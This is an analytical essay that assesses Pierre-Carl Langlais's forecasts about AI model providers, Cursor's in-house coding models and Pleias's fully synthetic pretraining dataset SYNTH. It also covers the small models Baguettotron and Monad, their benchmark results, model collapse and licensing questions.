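In the essay, Langlais quotes Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at the data company Databricks, who predicted that all providers of closed models "will stop selling APIs in the next 2-3 years", leaving only open models available through APIs. Langlais says that Rao "phrased it quite well".

The forecast runs until early 2028 and could still come true, but the market has moved the other way. Alphabet reported in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers were sending more than 16 billion tokens a minute directly through its API, up from 10 billion the quarter before. Pichai put the figure at 19 billion in May, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that it had reached nearly 32 billion by October. OpenAI and Anthropic also still sell their models by the token.

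Langlais was closer to the truth about model makers moving into applications. In May, the API accounted for about 27 trillion of Google's 105 trillion daily tokens, assuming that the total includes API traffic. Most of the rest presumably went through Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app. Google both sells access to its models and runs its own products, and Langlais doesn't explain in the essay why a company would have to choose. Selling tokens to other firms brings in revenue even when those firms compete with the seller's products.

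### Cursor

Cursor comes closest to a direct test of "training or being trained on". In March 2025, Langlais described it as one of the wrappers "scrambling to become hybrid AI training companies", and its small autocompletion model as an underrated asset. A year later Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model meant to compete with the models it was reselling. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. The article explains that Cursor needed its own model because Anthropic and OpenAI were both its suppliers and its competitors, and their cheap flat-rate plans left it little room on price. Langlais had described nearly the same pressure on wrappers.

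Cursor had, however, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, which it confirmed after users found references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing. In a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted, Moonshot described the rest as continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. Langlais had complained in 2025 that wrappers almost had to hide their training from investors, but in 2026 Cursor advertised its training and did not at first mention the base model.

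Composer 2.5 followed in May, on the same base. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the computing. If the two figures are comparable, Cursor's training had grown from three times the base model's computing to nearly six times. The new model scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of programming in several languages, between GPT-5.5 at 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says it rivals those models for a fraction of the price. That is true of the standard version, but the fast version, which Cursor uses by default for interactive work, costs as much per output token as GPT-5.4 did.

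These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning on chosen tasks works, but they weaken the idea that most wrappers cannot build the capacity to train models. Cursor could skip the most expensive stage because another company, Moonshot, had published a strong general model. Langlais partly anticipated this. At the end of the essay he describes DeepSeek's aim as providing "a universal infrastructure layer" on which others would build applications, and he mentions that Perplexity had trained its own variant of a DeepSeek model.

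Cursor's sale showed how exposed a wrapper can be. SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that European switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a cloud provider, but not those whose provider drops them. Cursor was better placed than most wrappers because it had its own models and had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July.

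In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says that it wants its models to be broadly available to developers but does not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken those terms by using OpenAI's data to train its own models. It would therefore be a mistake to count the cut-off as Rao's forecast coming true. The complaint also differs from Langlais's warning to wrappers, which was that the labs would train on them.

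### Investors and concentration

Langlais directs much of the essay at venture capital. He says that funds all assumed that the value lay in applications, that tokens would keep getting cheaper, that closed models would satisfy every customer, and that any kind of training was a waste of money. A single change in the technology could therefore hurt all their bets at once. Investors who wanted to spread their risk, he argues, should have put some money into training. Yet companies that trained models struggled to raise money, and he cites Prime Intellect, which had trained a model across scattered computers.

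Investors came to share part of this worry in February 2026, when software shares fell on fears that AI agents would replace those companies' products. The fall is evidence of what investors believed, but only weak evidence that models were already replacing the software. Many of the companies affected were also established software firms that had never been wrappers. The price SpaceX paid for Cursor suggests that applications can still be valuable, although by then Cursor was also training models.

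The advice also contains a tension. If the large labs will capture most of the value, an investor might reasonably buy shares in them and avoid a small company that has to compete with them. Langlais answers that search and coding were the easy cases. Much of the economy still runs on old rule-based systems, and he thinks small teams that know a field well could train models for it, perhaps as contractors to a lab that later buys them. New Savanna's blog post *Into the digital wilderness and beyond LLMs* (2025) discusses this part of the essay favorably and compares such teams to settlers mapping unexplored land.

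That future would still leave a few labs in control, which worries him. He wrote that only a handful of other companies train models, including Pleias, and that these companies and a few academic groups built and supported most of the open infrastructure for training. To show how much others depend on this small group, he cites the European projects that planned to use Common Corpus. His complaint that training is underfunded serves his own business, though that doesn't make it wrong. If investors accept that they have neglected training, Pleias can raise money more easily, and if governments worry about concentration, they have a reason to support companies like it.

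## Synthetic data, reasoning and small models

Openly usable text is scarce, and records of how people carry out tasks are even scarcer. Langlais proposes generating the missing data, an idea he set out in two essays on vintagedata.org. *Training as we know it might end* is undated, but he probably wrote it around May 2025, because he cites Absolute Zero, a method that appeared that month, and is still waiting for details of the data behind Qwen 3. In *Synthetic pretraining* (2026), he treats the change as already under way. Between the two essays, Pleias trained models on only generated text to see whether it would work.

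### What the term covers

Developers have long used synthetic data, meaning text that models or programs produce, to supply post-training with the example conversations that the web lacks. Langlais uses "synthetic pretraining" to mean using such data on a large scale from the start. In the 2026 essay, the term covers anything from a web corpus with some generated text to a corpus with no web text. *It's All Training*, a September 2026 paper by Langlais and his co-authors on the Pleias experiments, uses the term only for training that relies wholly on generated text.

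In rephrasing, a milder practice, a model rewrites a web page as, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, so the subject matter still depends on what the crawler found. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the answers or worked reasoning of a larger one, so what it can learn depends largely on the larger model's quality. Langlais insists that he is proposing something else, in which the developer picks the sources, specifies the exercises and checks the results, and the generating models can be fairly weak. His example is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system for formal mathematics. A large model broke each problem into smaller goals, a 7-billion-parameter model searched for proofs of them, and software checked the proofs.

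### The argument for designing data

The 2025 essay is based on the principle that "you get what you train on". Models trained on a lot of mathematics get better at it, and training on web text filtered to resemble school exams raises scores on exam-style tests. Langlais thinks that abilities only appeared to "emerge" from sheer scale.

The web lacks many of the examples that companies now want. Models that read images struggle with clocks and gauges because almost all the available pictures of them are product photographs. Few people describe online how they process a railway distress signal. Langlais concludes that developers should decide what a model needs to learn and then create the training examples.

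Langlais takes a more abstract case from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, whose research series *Physics of Language Models* studies how models learn. If one text gives Anna's birth year as the same as Ben's, and another gives Ben's as 1950, a model must combine the two to infer Anna's. According to Langlais, Allen-Zhu found that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, failed at such two-step inferences. Langlais blames web text, which he thinks never teaches the relation properly. Every design that Allen-Zhu tried failed, which is consistent with that explanation but also with a weakness that all the designs share.

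Allen-Zhu's main tool is the "synthetic playground", a set of artificial tasks in a formal notation, each isolating a skill such as memorising facts or applying nested rules. This isolation lets researchers compare two model designs fairly. Langlais wants to go further and train usable models in such an environment. That is a big step, because a model for general use has to handle the complications that the playground leaves out.

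Langlais expects that if training on synthetic data works, the separate stages of training will disappear, because the data can contain instructions and reasoning from the start. He also expects that "undefinite data yields undefinite improvement", provided the data is good, and that companies will train many small, specialised models.

Some mathematics supports the case for small models. In work that *It's All Training* cites, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 56 million parameters could store 14 megabytes. When the training text contained seven parts of junk for each useful part, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20, a loss that only a large model can absorb.

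### Memory, logic and simulation

In the 2026 essay, Langlais divides the work into three stages. He begins with memory, because a model retains a fact better when trained on many wordings of it than on one sentence repeated many times. In Meta's Active Reading experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied exercises generated from documents beat much larger models on factual questions.

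A model can also learn logical rules from systematic practice. For the geometry part of Seed-Prover, ByteDance's researchers used a program to derive new problems from more than 20 years of existing ones. It found more than 230 million in a run of over seven days. By Langlais's account, the largest collection of mathematics problems of all kinds holds slightly under a million.

The last stage simulates whole systems of work, much like the simulated web Langlais had proposed for search agents. MiniMax trained its M2.1 model on 100,000 programming environments. The company's system finds bug reports and proposed changes on GitHub, has models rate their difficulty, makes the easy ones harder and turns the trained model's failures into new exercises. Langlais has the least evidence for this stage because the large labs publish little about it, and he infers a good deal from how products such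 as Claude Code behave.

### How Pleias generated SYNTH

In *SYNTH* (2025), Pleias announced its own dataset, which covers mostly memory, with some logic. Pleias started with Wikipedia's "vital articles", about 50,000 topics that volunteers consider essential to an encyclopedia, and added specialised articles. Langlais's essay gives the total as about 56,000, while the September paper gives it as 58,698. Pleias also used some 3,700 pages from Wikibooks, mainly about cooking.

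A query model writes about a hundred questions from a single source paragraph, such as one on the Roman general Scipio Africanus. For each question, a program randomly chooses requirements such as the language, the difficulty and whether the imagined user is an expert, because without them a model keeps writing the same few kinds of question. One question in five is negative, absurd or ambiguous, so that the final model learns to correct the user, hedge or decline.

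A search tool then finds the most closely related paragraph elsewhere in the collection. A reasoning model receives the question and both paragraphs, and writes reasoning and an answer as if it had worked them out unaided. Pleias later trains another model on the question, reasoning and answer, but not the paragraphs, so that model has to store the facts in its parameters. The reasoning is written in an invented shorthand, with an arrow for "implies", a filled circle for a confident claim and an empty circle for a guess.

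Other parts of SYNTH train models to edit, answer from supplied documents and write creatively, including texts that avoid the letter "e". For arithmetic, Pleias took about 3,000 formalised exercises, changed the numbers and had a program recompute the answers. Only some of the material went through such formal checks or review by another model. Pleias found that discarding bad reasoning helped even though it left less data.

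The finished dataset has almost 80 billion tokens, about a fifth of them in languages other than English. In his December 2025 slides, Langlais put the amount generated at about 100 billion. The team generated half of it in three days, and had to recreate the set after accidentally losing data.

Langlais writes in the 2026 essay that Pleias built SYNTH "exclusively" on fine-tuned models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. These were Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which handled arithmetic, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. According to the September paper, Pleias fine-tuned them on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger Google model. Gemini produced 133 million tokens in 81,264 calls, about one token for every 600 in SYNTH. The small models did nearly all the writing, but they learned how from a frontier model, so SYNTH is further from Langlais's ideal, and closer to distillation, than the essay suggests.

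### Baguettotron and Monad

Baguettotron has 321 million parameters in 80 layers, an unusually deep and narrow shape that partly inspired its name. Pleias trained it on 200 billion tokens, about two and a half passes through SYNTH, in 54 hours on 16 H100 chips. Monad has 56 million parameters in 64 layers and works only in English.

In the release post, Pleias called Baguettotron "best in class" on three benchmarks: MMLU (four-option exam questions), GSM8K (mathematics problems) and HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents). The model card, *Baguettotron*, shows it scoring close to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and well ahead of a Gemma model of similar size. Pleias' *Monad* (2025) reports that the smaller model scores close to 30% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 8% on each of the other two. Pleias considers it the best contender for the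 smallest viable language model, but this holds only if the standard for "viable" is modest.

Outside testing has not supported the best-in-class claim. The Compact Language Model Index's *Small language model evaluation* ranks Baguettotron seventh of 18 models.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2 350M | 354 million | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 494 million | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 38.9 |
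| SmolLM2 135M | 135 million | 37.8 |
| Baguettotron | 321 million | 29.6 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 27.9 |

The index puts this kind of model at a disadvantage, and the ranking probably understates what Baguettotron can do. Half the score comes from everyday common sense and a quarter from grammar, neither of which an encyclopedia is designed to teach. The testers also use the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason first, and Pleias warns on the model card that Baguettotron does much worse on most tasks without its reasoning. Still, a SmolLM2 model less than half its size is the better choice for anyone who needs a quick common-sense answer.

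Pleias's own tests may instead favor its models. In the September paper, even Monad beats Gemma 3 270M and SmolLM2 360M on average across 22 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model has to write out an answer, from which a program extracts a letter, so a correct answer in a garbled format loses the point. SYNTH includes practice with multiple-choice questions. Pleias had written in *They Said It Couldn’t Be Done* that evaluation of small models is "fraught with problems". It has also become more careful in its claims. The September paper calls its models competitive and reports that they trail Qwen3 0.6B by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tasks and 0.7 on open-ended ones.

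The value of extreme depth is uncertain too. Pleias reported steady gains from adding layers, but an independent comparison, *The Optimal Architecture for Small Language Models*, found average scores of 38.50% with 32 layers and 38.15% with 12. Pleias chose a more ordinary 48 layers for its later 600-million-parameter model.

### How much the data contributed

Langlais and his co-authors trained three 600-million-parameter models to isolate the effect of training data, since finished models from different companies also differ in other ways. The three had the same design and number of training steps, but one learned from SYNTH, one from English Wikipedia and one from educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers gave them extra training on conversations and exam questions.

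| Training data | Extra training | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | None | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |

This is the best evidence for Langlais's position, and the gap is large. But the two comparison models still scored no better than chance on the multiple-choice tests, and neither was trained on the broad web mixture that a developer would normally use. The Wikipedia model was trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times. The researchers equalised the compute used for training but not the compute used to make the data. When the compute for generating SYNTH is divided among the four models they trained on it, the SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as either comparison model. Anyone who downloads the finished dataset does not have to repeat the generation.

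Another experiment weakens the case for a reasoning model. The researchers removed the reasoning from SYNTH, kept the questions and answers, and trained the 600-million-parameter model again. Its multiple-choice score fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 41.8%, and its open-ended score fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. The losses were concentrated in TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and in questions about nuclear engineering, where scores fell by 9 to 10 points each. With only one run of each model, small differences mean little. Most of SYNTH's advantage seems to come from showing the model chosen facts repeatedly in varied questions and answers, which supports the stage Langlais calls memory more than the claims about reasoning.

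### Model collapse

If a model generates the training text for its successor, rare material can disappear. A phrase that appears in one document out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 documents, and if it is absent, the successor cannot learn it. After several generations, the text becomes more uniform and errors accumulate, an effect known as model collapse.

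Langlais complains that academic discussion of collapse relies on "dated and rudimentary" pipelines. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) partly supports him. Rephrased text caused no degradation at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style text generated from scratch by models produced the patterns collapse theory predicts. SYNTH is closer to rephrasing, since its factual exercises start from real passages. Langlais and his co-authors argue that this grounding and the variety of tasks mitigate collapse "by construction". But they report no experiment in which a SYNTH-trained model generates data for the next model, the kind of repetition that risks collapse.

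Generated text can also lose variety in ways that are easy to miss. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compares generated dialogue with real conversation. The vocabulary matched, but the generated dialogue had far fewer fragments and false starts.

### Microsoft's retreat and narrow tests

Microsoft had tried nearly the same thing in 2023. Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained mainly on generated textbooks and matched models ten times its size on common-sense tests. Hugging Face publicly reproduced the approach with Cosmo-1B. Microsoft then went back to mixing in selected web text.

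Langlais thinks both teams underestimated the job. People who write all of a model's data are tempted to aim at benchmarks, and they miss abilities that users take for granted, many of which web text supplies by accident. This explanation of the retreat is convincing, and it also applies to Langlais's own project. SYNTH contains no code, because adding it would have delayed the release. The team also had to design behaviour such as refusing a question, which models may learn from ordinary text at scale, according to the September paper. The paper lists mixed training sets as future work, so Pleias may eventually adopt them, as Microsoft did.

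SYNTH, too, seems to be aimed at benchmarks. Pleias added the articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in its intermediate tests, and Langlais and his co-authors acknowledge that their choice of articles suits standard benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct danger, that generated data may contain the test questions themselves unless developers filter them out.

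The researchers tested one model on about 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among SYNTH's sources. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for articles that were. When it answered, the share of checkable claims that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined only 7%, and its accuracy stayed at 81%. Designed data can evidently train a model to decline many questions outside its knowledge. But the result undercuts the promise of indefinite improvement, and the paper concedes that the source articles put "a hard ceiling" on the model's knowledge.

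### Larger models and other groups' results

Pleias's largest attempt has 13 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token. It reached the same loss as the 600-million-parameter model after training on about a third as many tokens. This result is encouraging, though the model is still small by current standards. In the release post, Pleias accepted that fully synthetic training will not "(yet?)" produce a GPT-5 at home.

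For larger amounts of data, the evidence comes mostly from mixtures of synthetic and original text. Researchers at Hugging Face and the University of Sheffield generated more than a trillion tokens for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Web text rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of questions and answers consistently outperformed both curated web text and earlier synthetic datasets. This is strong independent evidence that the form of the data matters. However, the rewritten material still came from the web, and the results depended substantially on which original text the researchers mixed in.

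*BeyondWeb*, from DatologyAI, supports a different claim by Langlais, that a developer can generate good data without a very strong model. It found diminishing returns from using models larger than 3 billion parameters to rewrite text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that gains at 1.1 billion parameters carried over to text and tasks the generated data had not targeted. By October 2026, *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions* could describe virtually all frontier models as trained on synthetic data. Langlais was therefore right about the direction of the field, but these results give no reason to think that a leading model could do without human text.

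His case is stronger for small, specialised models. Pleias turned 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles into about 460 million tokens of exercises. Training on them raised its 600-million-parameter model's score on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%. The same model could not call software tools until Pleias generated data for that skill. It then scored 53.1%, against 49.2% for FunctionGemma, a smaller Google model built for tool calling. These are Pleias's own measurements, but they are a good illustration of "you get what you train on".

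SYNTH is also useful for experiments. Baguettotron began scoring above chance on MMLU within two hours of training, after fewer than 10 billion tokens, so researchers can compare designs with short training runs. Langlais used SYNTH this way in May 2026, when he tried to confirm the Aurora results.

### Whether generated text can be open

Anyone can download SYNTH, reuse it under a permissive licence and find the article behind an exercise, so it meets Langlais's definition of open data. The training data of the models that generated it does not, because Google and Alibaba have not published the text on which they trained Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3. Willison raised this problem in December 2024, after Pleias mentioned supplementing its corpus with more than 30 billion generated words. If the models had been trained on unlicensed text, he wrote, using their output could look like "a form of copyright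 laundering".

Copyright protects original expression, and Langlais argues in his slides that the output of a well-designed pipeline has no author and is in the public domain by default. At most, this settles who owns the new text. It leaves open how the generator's maker obtained its training data and whether the generator sometimes repeats protected passages. Starting from Wikipedia probably makes repetition less likely, but it doesn't change how the generator's training data was obtained.

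Contracts raise a separate difficulty. In the release post, Pleias named Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS as models whose makers no longer restrict the use of their output, but it did not name Gemma or Gemini. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a model counts as a derivative of Gemma if its developer trained it on Gemma's output to make it perform similarly, although the output itself does not count. Those terms may therefore cover Baguettotron but not SYNTH, depending on how one reads "similarly". A March 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also barred customers from using the service to develop competing models, though Google may have changed that rule before Pleias used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

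Pleias has withheld its training and generation code as well, as the September paper confirms. The European Open Source AI Index's *Baguettotron* entry lists published data and weights but no training code. Outsiders can inspect the data, but to produce more of it they would have to rebuild the pipeline from the paper's description.

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model learn how the documents in a training set relate to one another and then write new documents to add to it. A stricter version of the idea would apply this method to Common Corpus. That would avoid generators with undisclosed training data, but the new text would depend on what a model can learn from Common Corpus alone.
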